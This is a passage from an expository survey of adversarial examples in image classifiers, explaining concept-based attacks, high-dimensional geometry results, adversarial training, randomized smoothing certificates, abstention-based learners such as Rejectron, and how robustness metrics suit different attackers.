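These images are not errors under Song's definition because they lie outside O, where there is no o(x) to compare with the classifier's label. The MNIST network also had no correct label available, because it could choose only among the ten digits. At best it could have reported low confidence, so its mistake was the 99.99% confidence rather than the choice of digit.

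Whether such an image counts as an error in practice depends on whether the system has a right response to nonsense. A phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face should stay locked when shown static. A voice assistant should ignore recordings that people cannot understand, but Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which devices acted on them. A spammer, however, has to get certain content across, which already rules out meaningless messages.

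### One particular dog

An attacker may need a picture of one particular dog, which is less restrictive than having to use one given photograph but more restrictive than being free to use any picture of a dog. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, call the particular dog a concept. The attacker can change the pose, background and viewpoint but cannot substitute another dog. A harasser who wants compromising pictures of a particular person has the same constraint if any such picture will do.

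Zhang and colleagues describe an attack as sampling from a product of two probability distributions:

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x)

p_vic is high for images to which the classifier confidently gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and p_dis is high for images that resemble the original. With only one photograph of a dog, p_dis is narrow, and few images score well on both. With many photographs of the same dog, p_dis is wider and overlaps more with p_vic.

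The test covered 26 animals, toys and household objects, each with five or six photographs. An image generator produced 30 more pictures of each object in new settings, and a diffusion model then learned p_dis from the enlarged set. The attack had full access to the classifier and had to make it give each object 30 different wrong labels, one per task, for 780 tasks in total. It could generate ten images per task and keep the best.

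The concept attack succeeded in 97.82% of the tasks, compared with 59.23% for the same method with a single photograph and also ten attempts. Its images also scored higher in a user study of similarity to the original, with 0.97 or 0.88, depending on the rule for picking the best image, against 0.80 for the single-photograph attack. Fixing only the dog, rather than the exact photograph, therefore removed most of the failures, even though the attacker still could not choose the subject.

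The images rarely fooled other classifiers. Even when Zhang and colleagues counted an image as successful if the target label was among the classifier's top five, the highest success rate was 11.54% on ordinary classifiers and 6.41% on those trained against perturbations.

### Errors that random inputs almost never hit

All these experiments depend in some way on people, generators or labelled photographs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) removed that dependence by using an artificial task whose right answer can be calculated. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on, and the point's distance from the centre gives the correct answer.

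A neural network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A search then started at random points and moved each one along its sphere in the direction that most increased the network's loss. Each point stayed on its sphere, so its true label stayed the same. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

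The paper puts the network's error rate at less than one in 10 million. Gilmer and colleagues cited the same experiment later that year with a rate below one in 100 million. The test cannot establish the lower figure, because a network that was wrong on one in 20 million points would still pass more than a third of the time. But a simpler network in the same paper also had errors, even though its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

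That network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so easy to find. After a rotation of the axes, it calculates

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer" if the total is above 1. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the αs. A random point spreads its weight over all 500 of them, and the average comes out safely below 1. But if one α is 1.1, a point that lies entirely along that axis has a total of 1.1, and the network gets it wrong. In the trained network, 325 of the 500 αs were outside the range that gives no errors. An attacker who can read the αs can write down an error immediately, while one who submits random points would need about 10²⁰ tries.

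On the spheres, an attacker gains little from choosing the starting point, because the distance to the nearest error is almost the same from everywhere. The paper proves an upper limit on the average distance for any classifier. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10, and cutting the error rate to one in 10 million raises this limit only to about 0.23. This is because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator, so even a small patch of errors around one pole comes close to most points.

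The search found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions. With unlimited training data, the simpler network learned a perfect rule, so there were no errors to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* judges that this geometry is probably not enough by itself to explain adversarial examples in real images. The original paper's calculation for MNIST supports this. An error set covering 1% of the digits could be at an average distance of up to 6.59 from them, but an ordinary network that was wrong on 0.7% of the digits had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

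## Defences for given inputs and for any input

On MNIST, errors lie much closer to the digits than geometry alone requires, so a defence could push them further away. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing try to do this. They protect the neighbourhood of a given input, which is everything a limited perturbation can turn it into.

### Protecting the neighbourhood of an input

In adversarial training, the designer trains a classifier on attacked copies of its own training images. The training program looks for the perturbation of each image that increases the loss most within the size limit. It then adjusts the classifier so that the altered images get their original labels, attacks the adjusted classifier, and so on. If θ stands for the numbers inside the classifier that training adjusts, the goal is

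the θ that minimises E[ the largest L(f_θ(x + δ), y) with ‖δ‖ < ε ]

E is an average over training images, so a rare kind of image has little influence on the result, even if an attacker would choose that kind.

Madry and colleagues used adversarial training for the MNIST defence that failed against altered backgrounds and random lines. It was much harder to break with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, the limit it was designed for. Gilmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit, although Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had by then shown that 18 other defences were weaker than first reported. But adversarial training only approximates the search for the worst perturbation, so it can't prove that a better search would fail.

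Randomized smoothing does give a proof. The designer takes any classifier f and runs it on many copies of the input, each with random noise added to every pixel. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often. Let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy of x, and suppose that p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g then gives the same label to every input within a distance

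R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p.

If σ is 0.25 and p is 90%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could use up this distance by changing one pixel value by 0.32, or by changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.006 each.

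The formula comes from the worst case, in which f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves x. If f gives the label to a share p of the noisy copies, x is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations of the noise from that boundary. The label keeps its majority until x reaches the boundary, at r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The defender has to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 0.62. The owner of one picture may accept the remaining risk, of up to one in a thousand, that this estimate is too high. But among 10,000 certificates, about ten could be based on estimates that are too high. A chosen-input attacker can look for those certificates, although even they may not have an error within their radius.

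### What a certificate promises

Suppose that g labels a picture correctly and the picture has a valid certificate with radius 0.32. An attacker who must use this picture, and can change it by no more than 0.32, cannot get it misclassified, however much they know about the classifier. The certificate doesn't cover larger changes, such as a different crop. It also doesn't show that the label is right, because a picture that g gets wrong can have a certificate too. Changes within that certificate's radius won't correct the error.

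An attacker who can choose the input can avoid the certified ones. For the stronger of the two certified MNIST classifiers that Song's group attacked, up to 5.8% of test digits lacked a guarantee against changes of 0.1 per pixel. An attacker with 100 random test digits would expect up to about six without a guarantee, and one who draws new digits isn't limited to the test set.

An uncertified input has no guarantee, but an attack on it may still fail, because the smoothing formula assumes the worst possible decision boundary and the real one may be much further from the input. The attacker therefore has to test the uncertified inputs to find which ones they can use.

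The defender can also compute a radius for each submitted picture and abstain if the radius is too small. Suppose the system answers only when the radius is at least 0.32. If it answers on an altered picture x′, then g gives the same label to everything within 0.32 of x′, including the original x if the attacker changed it by no more than 0.32. So if g labels x correctly, the attacker can cause an abstention but not a wrong answer, even if x itself has no certificate. This rule lowers coverage, because the system also abstains on ordinary pictures with small radii. The guarantee does not cover pictures that g already mislabels.

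### Moving after the attacker

Abstention can be more useful if the defender sees the attacker's input first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the order of moves matters a great deal. If the attacker settles on a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley did this when spammers commonly misspelt suspicious words, and built a filter that withstood the misspellings. Most defences against perturbations must instead be chosen first and withstand whatever attacks come later.

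*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker to submit any input and the defender to act after the attacker. The changes to an input can be much larger than a small perturbation. In one of the paper's examples, spammers cover explicit images with large coloured rectangles to get them past a filter.

A classifier that labels every input can't guarantee few errors against an attacker who can submit any input. Some inputs are so unlike the training data that nothing indicates their label. An attacker who finds one misclassified input can also submit it repeatedly until almost every answer is wrong. The classifier therefore has to be able to abstain. It also has to process many test inputs together, because a repeated input may look normal until thousands of copies appear.

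The game has four steps:

1. The learner receives n random inputs from a distribution P, with their correct labels, and picks a classifier h that fits them all.
2. Nature draws n ordinary test inputs from P.
3. The attacker replaces as many of these as they like with any inputs they like. They have unlimited computing power and know everything so far, including the correct labels and the learner's program.
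4. The learner sees the resulting batch without labels and decides on which inputs h should answer.

The learner's goal is for h to answer wrongly on only a small share of the submitted batch and to reject only a small share of the ordinary inputs from step 2. Rejecting the attacker's inputs carries no penalty, since an attacker might submit only nonsense.

### Rejecting what the training data leave open

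Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches for a second rule c that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with h on as many test inputs as possible. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, Rejectron rejects every input on which they disagree. It then repeats the search, counting only the remaining test inputs, and stops when it finds no rule that disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch. Each round removes more than ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

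Suppose each rule labels a number positive if it lies in a certain interval and negative otherwise, and the true interval runs from 33 to 66. The training data contain positive examples from 40 to 60, and negative examples at or below 30 and at or above 70. The learner picks the interval from 40 to 60 as h. Any interval that fits the data must start between 30 and 40 and end between 60 and 70, so the data determine every label outside these two gaps.

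The attacker knows that h is wrong at 35 and replaces 300 of the 1,000 test inputs with 35. Only four ordinary inputs fall in either gap, all between 60 and 69. With ε set to 1%, Rejectron finds an interval such as 31 to 69, which fits the training data and disagrees with h on all 304 inputs in the gaps. It rejects everything between 31 and 40 and between 60 and 69. It then stops, because no interval that fits the training data disagrees with h on any remaining test input. The attacker has caused no errors, but Rejectron has rejected four ordinary inputs.

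If the training data contain no positive examples, h can label every input negative. The true interval must lie between two neighbouring training inputs. Rejectron rejects the test inputs in any gap that holds more than 1% of the batch, and h labels the rest negative. All the errors fall in the gap that contains the true interval, so they make up at most 1% of the batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that this case could apply to a filter that has to detect illegal images without having any in its training data.

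The general proof that errors are rare starts from the fact that the true rule fits the training data and is therefore one of the candidates for c. If the inputs that were still accepted but that h got wrong made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on all of those inputs, and Rejectron would not have stopped.

Rejectron rarely rejects ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training input, and ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution. If the rules are simple enough, a region with no training inputs is unlikely to contain many ordinary test inputs. The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points to which the rules can give every combination of labels. For intervals, d is 2 because they can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle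 one.

If the learner sets ε to

ε* = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors and the share of rejected ordinary inputs are both at most ε*. For intervals, with n at 10,000 and δ at 1%, this limit is 7.6%. With a million inputs it is 0.9%. The learner can also trade one kind of failure for the other. Setting ε to 1% with 10,000 inputs guarantees at most 1% errors, but raises the limit on rejections to 57%.

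Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some classes of rules, no algorithm can do much better. The best possible limit shrinks roughly as √(d/n), compared with d/n when there is no attacker. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times as much data instead of twice as much.

### Many errors or only one

These limits apply to the batch as a whole. If the attacker in the interval example submits 35 only five times, the two gaps contain just nine inputs. That is under 1% of the batch, so Rejectron rejects nothing and all five attacks succeed. A watch seller can likewise get one message past such a filter. But if the seller then sends it to everybody and the copies make up more than ε of a batch, Rejectron will reject enough of them to bring the errors back under the limit.

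A fixed-input attacker also needs only one error, so the limits guarantee nothing about any particular input. For some attackers, a rejection is as useful as an error. Someone who wants a competitor's order held back could fill the batch with similar messages, and if the training data don't determine the labels of those messages, Rejectron may reject the order along with them. The proof limits how many ordinary inputs can be rejected this way, but the attacker may be able to choose which ones.

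Goldwasser and colleagues tested the repeated-error attack on eight lower-case handwritten letters. Their attacker found one misclassified example of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, then a leading classifier that can abstain, decides which inputs to reject without seeing the test batch. Its error rate was 76.78% in this test, compared with 0.81% in a test where the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters.

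Their own method trained a second classifier to distinguish the test batch from the training data, and rejected inputs that this classifier clearly assigned to the test batch. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. It was a simplified form of a Rejectron variant that needs no labels, and the proofs do not cover the simplified form.

### Why the proof does not cover deep networks

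Rejectron needs a batch of test inputs, and its proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the class of rules being learned and stays the same after training. If the best rule in that class is wrong on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below 3.5%. Rejectron also needs a learner that can find the rule with the fewest errors on any set of labelled examples, which programs that train deep networks are not guaranteed to do.

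The flexibility of deep networks is a bigger problem. A large network can fit all the training data and still give almost any labels to other images. Rejectron could therefore find a network that agrees with h on every training image but disagrees on every test image, and would then reject all the test images.

The formula leads to the same conclusion. A network's VC dimension, d, grows with its number of adjustable weights, so suppose that d is one million. With a million training images, the limit on errors is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. Lowering it to 10% would take almost seven billion training images and as many test images.

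Later work has looked for classes of rules and kinds of data that make the computation feasible. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner can reject a whole batch and doesn't have to pick out individual inputs. The paper shows that this is no harder than rejecting individual inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that it is also no easier if the training data can have any distribution. A learner that rejects a batch has detected some difference between that batch and the training data. Their method uses many such detections to divide the inputs into regions, then rejects the regions that contain mostly test inputs.

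The result means that known computational obstacles also apply to the batch version, even for rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. An efficient method for such rules would also solve what Klivans and colleagues call a long-standing open problem in learning theory. They avoid the obstacle by letting the learner ask, before it sees the test batch, for the labels of inputs it chooses.

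Another approach is to assume that the training data have a convenient distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) uses such assumptions to give the first provably efficient algorithms for neural networks, including one for networks with a single hidden layer. These algorithms accept or reject a whole batch of inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a method that rejects individual inputs, also under an assumption about the training distribution. If a spam filter can only reject whole batches, an attacker can hold up everybody's mail by sending enough strange messages.

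### One input at a time

A spam filter usually has to handle each message as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of T inputs into which an attacker can insert any number of their own. The learner answers or abstains on each input, then sees the correct label. It never finds out which inputs came from the attacker. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input did not come from the attacker.

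A learner that must answer every input may be unable to learn even a simple threshold. Suppose that all numbers above some unknown value are labelled positive. An attacker can keep submitting the midpoint of the range still in doubt, where the learner can do no better than guess. If abstention is allowed, the learner can decline to answer on those midpoints without penalty.

A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can do very well. The best method so far is in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026). The learner keeps a score for how much the rules that still fit the data could disagree. For each new input, it works out what the score would become if the correct label were positive and if it were negative. If the score would stay high either way, the learner abstains. Otherwise,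 it predicts the label that would leave the higher score, so a mistake always cuts the score by at least a quarter.

The score starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, where β is a setting the learner chooses, and never falls below 1. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 2T/β. For intervals, with T and β both at one million, the learner makes at most 96 mistakes and abstains on two ordinary inputs on average. These limits hold however many of the million inputs come from the attacker.

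The learner does much worse if it doesn't know the distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that for some classes, even with a VC dimension of 1, mistakes and wrongful abstentions over T rounds must then total at least a constant multiple of √T. Their construction splits the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own kind of input. Only one block is genuine, and the learner can't tell which. In each round, an abstention has about a 1 in √T chance of being wrongful, and an answer has a similar chance of being wrong, which adds up to about √T over all the rounds.

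*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) showed that a learner can still succeed for every class with a finite VC dimension d if the attacker fixes their inputs in advance. The learner's mistakes and wrongful abstentions over T rounds grew roughly as T^(3/4). In November, Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT), which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

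These results are still far from practical use. Against attackers who adapt to the learner's answers, the new method works only for classes with extra structure. For rules that use a weighted sum of pixels, its limits contain a term that grows as the fifth power of the number of pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and 784⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁴, more than the number of inputs in any realistic stream. The computing time also typically grows exponentially with d. The theory mostly assumes that the labels are correct. Heinzler's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), allows random label errors, but only for thresholds. It also corrects inaccuracies in the proofs by Goel and colleagues.

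If a learner can make at most 96 mistakes, an attacker who needs only one success may still succeed. But all the attackers together can succeed at most 96 times, because the learner sees the correct label after each mistake and uses it to rule out wrong answers. To get these labels, a spam filter would depend on its users to report the spam that gets through.

### Limits outside the classifier

The theory lets attackers submit any input as often as they like, but the owner of a real system can often stop them.

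| Measure | Effect on a chosen-input attacker | Effect on a fixed-input attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on attempts | Fewer inputs to try | Fewer chances to adjust the input |
| Account ban | Each failure costs an account | The same, and the defender can watch for that input |
| Extra sensor | Has to fool both sensors | The same |
| User confirmation | Can't give orders unnoticed | The same |
| Content that the defender dictates | Loses most of the choice | Can't prepare the whole input in advance |

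A limit on attempts reduces the advantage of choosing the input. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, an attacker with three attempts has only about a 3% chance of success. A limit can also help against a fixed-input attacker, because many attacks alter the input step by step and watch how the classifier responds. The random lines on MNIST digits needed a median of six tries, so a limit of five would have stopped at least half of those attacks. But a limit does little against an attacker of either kind who has a copy of the classifier to practise on.

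Banning accounts makes failed attempts cost money. If a new account costs $1 and one attempt in twenty succeeds, an attacker spends $20 on average for each success. That may deter a troll but not a spammer who earns $100 from each success. A fixed-input attacker also reveals the picture with the first failure, so the site can store a perceptual hash of it and watch for altered copies, although attackers can evade such hashes too.

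Gilmer and colleagues note that sites can also let users report prohibited content, which makes the classifier's errors less serious. Reporting helps less with a compromising photograph than with a troll's picture, because the photograph may do most of its harm in the first hour.

Extra sensors make both kinds of attack harder. Apple's face unlock uses a depth map and a heat map as well as an ordinary picture, so a printed photograph isn't enough to fool it, though Gilmer and colleagues cite a successful attack. An attacker who can fool each of two sensors 5% of the time will fool both 0.25% of the time only if the failures are independent, and a good mask might fool both at once. To protect against an attack on the stop sign at one junction, a car could check a stored map of signs, which would help even if somebody had knocked the sign over.

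User confirmation is a simple defence for voice assistants. Gilmer and colleagues cite a suggestion by Carlini's group that the device notify its owner whenever it receives a command. This works whether the attacker needs a particular command or would accept any, provided somebody is there to notice.

The defender can also dictate part of the input. A bank might ask a caller to read out six random digits, or a face check might ask for a series of head movements in random order. A recording of six digits that an attacker made in advance has a one in a million chance of matching. Drawing a fresh hash key after a document arrives works in the same way, because the attacker has to choose the document before learning what the test will be. Software that imitates a voice live can read out the requested digits, so this check stops only attacks prepared in advance.

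After such a check, an attacker who could have submitted anything has to work with content that somebody else picked. They may only be able to make small changes to it, which is the case that adversarial training and certificates address. An email provider can't impose this limit on spammers, because the sender decides what to write.

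## What each robustness measure says about each attacker

An email provider needs a robustness measure that fits senders who can write anything, but the usual measure, robust accuracy, describes an attacker who cannot choose the input.

### An average over random inputs

Let d(x) again be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier get x wrong, and set it to 0 if the classifier already gets x wrong. Robust accuracy at a size limit ε is then

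ρ(ε) = E[ 1 if d(x) > ε, otherwise 0 ], where x comes at random from the data

Gilmer and colleagues call this measure "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". If ρ(ε) is 60%, an attacker who receives a random picture and can change it by at most ε will fail six times in ten. The measure doesn't show whether the attacker would fail on a particular picture, or how long an attacker who can freely choose the input would have to search for an error.

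Researchers estimate ρ(ε) from a sample. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used 1,000 pictures for each model, which puts an estimate of 60% within about three percentage points of the true average. A sample of that size is large enough to estimate an average but can miss rare weak spots. If a model withstood every attack on all 1,000 pictures, as many as one picture in 334 could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 new pictures would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

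A measured robust accuracy is also an upper bound, because a stronger attack might lower it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) used AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. AutoAttack also supplies the scores for RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with a much larger pool of attacks. When the limit was on the largest change to any pixel value, AutoAttack came within 2% of the pool's combined result on every model, as measured by an index that covers all values of ε. The bound is therefore fairly tight for the models they tested.

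Robust accuracy at one fixed limit is still the standard measure. Scionis and colleagues called it the main metric in July 2026, while proposing a replacement. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines it as a probability over inputs and lists simple distance limits among the most common threat models. *RDI* (2025), which also proposes a new measure, uses attack success rate and "adversarial accuracy" as baselines.

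"Adversarial accuracy" in that paper means one minus the attack success rate, which may differ from robust accuracy. Many researchers count an attack as a success only if the classifier got the original picture right. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller report a classifier that gets 84.22% of ordinary pictures right and then gets 41.31% of those wrong under attack. One minus the success rate is 58.69%, but robust accuracy is 49.43%, because the pictures that the classifier got wrong from the start also count as failures, and a pool attacker would use those pictures first.

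### Two models and four attackers

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, classify the same five pictures. The table gives invented values of d(x) for each classifier and picture, in steps of 1/255 of the brightness scale.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Model B | 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The safer model depends on the attacker:

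| Attacker | Suitable measure | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must use picture 1 | Distance for picture 1 | 1 | 9 | B |
| Must use picture 2 | Distance for picture 2 | 10 | 6 | A |
| Receives a random picture | Robust accuracy at a limit of 8 | 80% | 60% | A |
| Picks the easiest of the five | Smallest distance | 1 | 6 | B |
| Picks the easiest and has to limit queries | Queries to first success | 40 | 900 | B |
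| May submit anything | Confident errors found at 80% coverage | 1 | 0 | B |

When an attacker must use one particular picture, the defender wants to know d(x) for that picture but can usually only narrow it to a range. An attack that succeeds with a change of 9 shows that d(x) is at most 9, and a certificate with a radius of 4 shows that it is more than 4. Changes between 4 and 9 may or may not work. Averages are uncertain in the same way. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), which deals with changes to text, reports both a verified accuracy, based on certificates, and an adversarial accuracy, based on attacks. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

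At a limit of 8, model A has higher robust accuracy than model B and is also safer against an attacker with a random pool of pictures. With three pictures in the pool, the attacker beats A 49% of the time and B 78% of the time. At any single limit, the model with the higher robust accuracy is also safer against a random pool of any size.

B is safer when the attacker is limited to smaller changes. At a limit of 4, B's robust accuracy is 100% and A's is still 80%, because a change of 1 is enough to make A misclassify its weak picture. A defender who expects a pool attacker should therefore look at the lowest distances, or at ρ(ε) for small ε. The number of queries to first success, which Suya and colleagues counted, also reflects how hard it is for the attacker to find the weak picture.

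In the last row, both models may abstain. Without abstention, a free-choice attacker with enough attempts would beat both, because each model makes errors within 8 steps of some picture. The table assumes that B abstains on its altered pictures, while A remains confident about its altered picture 1.

### The whole curve

Real models also change rank when the limit changes. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet at various values of ε. On CIFAR-10, with ε limiting the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places as ε changed. On ImageNet, with ε limiting the largest change to any pixel value, all ten moved by at least two places.

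They therefore recommend plotting ρ(ε) for every ε. They also propose a single score for each model, which is the area under its curve divided by the area under the curve of a hypothetical ideal model. For each picture, the ideal model's distance is the largest that any of the models achieves.

The area under a curve is the mean distance, because a picture with distance d counts as correct for every limit from 0 to d and so adds d to the total. In the invented example, the mean is 9.2 for A, 8.0 for B and 10.8 for the ideal model, which gives scores of 0.85 for A and 0.74 for B. A scores higher, although an attacker can fool it by changing picture 1 by a single step. The score doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of ε, but it still averages over inputs, so only the curve shows a pool attacker's chances.

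Each curve also covers only one kind of change. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested classifiers for 100 of the ImageNet categories and counted a picture as correct only if the classifier withstood five different attacks on it, including warping and recolouring. Accuracy was 0.5% after training against attacks with a limit on the largest pixel change, and 12.3% after training against attacks with a limit on the sum of squared changes. The paper's own method, which trains on changes that a neural network estimates people would barely notice, reached 32.5% without training on any of the five attacks.

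The worst-case score is a better measure for an attacker who is stuck with one picture but can choose how to alter it, because an average over attacks can hide poor worst-case performance. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that in a 2017 contest with 107 submitted defences, the best ones got more than 90% of all the adversarial images right, but their worst-case scores were much lower.

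### Similar averages, different weak spots

A single successful attack inside a certificate's radius disproves the certificate, but Jung and Szyller note that one success can't disprove a robust accuracy of 90%, which already allows for failures. They add that such a figure gives no information about "the samples that are the easiest to attack".

To look for weak spots, they took 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, mostly ones close to a decision boundary, and gave each the label that a classifier had rated second most likely. After training, they took the pictures, which they call canaries, whose false label the classifier had learned, and tried to restore the original label with changes of up to 8/255. They tested Madry's adversarial training and two later variants: TRADES, which balances robustness against ordinary accuracy, and MART, which gives more weight to pictures that the classifier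 gets wrong.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Attack success, ordinary pictures | Attack success, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

TRADES has the lowest robust accuracy of the three, but its canaries are by far the hardest to attack. This is some evidence that how real models rank depends on whether the test uses typical or weak inputs.

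However, the last column doesn't give a pool attacker's success rate. An attacker who can't alter the training data has no canaries, and a successful attack on a canary makes the model give the correct answer. The three defences also learned different shares of the false labels, from 67% for Madry to 98% for TRADES, so the last column covers a different set of pictures for each defence.

Jung and Szyller ran the same test on randomized smoothing. The average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary pictures and 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius, so the guarantees held, but the average for ordinary pictures would have overstated the certified radius of the weakest ones.

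### One confident error

The bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues designed in 2018 uses a measure that suits attackers who can freely choose their inputs. It considers only whether attackers can find any unambiguous picture that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

At least three people judge each submitted picture. All of them must be certain that it shows one of the two objects and no trace of the other, not even a toy or a drawing. The object must fill at least half the picture, with nothing cut off or hidden. The organisers planned to publish new attacks and defences every week, and to offer a prize for breaking the most promising defences. The first defence to survive 90 days after that would win half the total prize money.

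The paper states the rule against abstaining too often in three ways. The first requires a classifier to reach 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary pictures, the second lets it abstain on at most 20% of them, and the third requires it to "obtain perfect accuracy on 80%". A classifier that never abstains and is right 85% of the time would meet the first two versions. But it would be very unlikely to win, because attackers could submit ordinary pictures until it got one confidently wrong.

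If a defence survived for 90 days, skilled people with a reason to search would have failed to find an error in that time, though errors could still exist. Each team could submit only ten pictures a day, but it would have the classifier's code and could test as many pictures as it liked in private. Robust accuracy doesn't measure how long a defence withstands such a search.

Brown and colleagues also estimated what fraction of the attackers' possible images an ordinary perturbation test covers. They counted all the images within 16 brightness steps of any of 40,152 ImageNet test pictures. By their formula, these make up less than one in 10^47,000 of all possible images of that size. (The paper gives one in 10^4494, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) Nearly all the other images look like static, which the judges would reject, so the proportion is more relevant to attackers with no content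 constraint than to this contest.

Before the contest, the organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two change pixels and use only the classifier's outputs, while the third shifts and rotates the picture. Brown and colleagues beat the first two with a trivial trick, adding slight random noise to each picture and rounding the outputs to 0 or 1. One attack moves along the decision boundary, which the noise kept changing. The other follows small changes in the outputs, which the rounding removed. A win against fixed attacks can therefore mean little, since the trick made the classifier no better at recognising birds.

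Brown and Olsson announced the warm-up on 13 September 2018 in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The contest with prizes would open only once researchers had conclusively beaten the three attacks. The paper and the announcement cover nothing after the warm-up, so they provide no evidence that any defence has lasted 90 days. Two years later, Laidlaw and colleagues credited the challenge with raising the problem of robustness to more general attacks, not with solving it.

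### Confident answers to static

If no person checks the input, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone, the attacker can use images that the judges would reject. To measure how varied such images are, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned at least 90% confidence to a chosen class, such as "cat". They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent ways the resulting images differed.

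A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. The images that an undefended network confidently classified as cats varied in about 3,060 independent ways, compared with 10 to 20 for real pictures of cats. Since volume typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues infer that the network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people would.

Robust accuracy is of some use here, since across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer dimensions. But even the most robust networks had far more dimensions than real pictures do, so someone who wants to know how a phone responds to meaningless images should test it on them.

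### When a defence adds ordinary errors

The error rate on a test set is the best unbiased estimate of how often a classifier fails on inputs like those in the set. Training against perturbations often makes a classifier worse on ordinary pictures, and so easier to beat with the test set attack. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that people should assume such a defence reduces security.

Goodfellow, who disagreed with his co-authors, argued that a test set seldom matches the conditions in which people use a classifier. It is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. If attackers send a share q of the inputs, the overall error rate is

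(1 − q) · ordinary error + q · error under attack

Suppose a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by C and lowers the error rate under attack by S. If a fraction q of inputs are attacked, the defence lowers the overall error rate when q is greater than C/(C + S).

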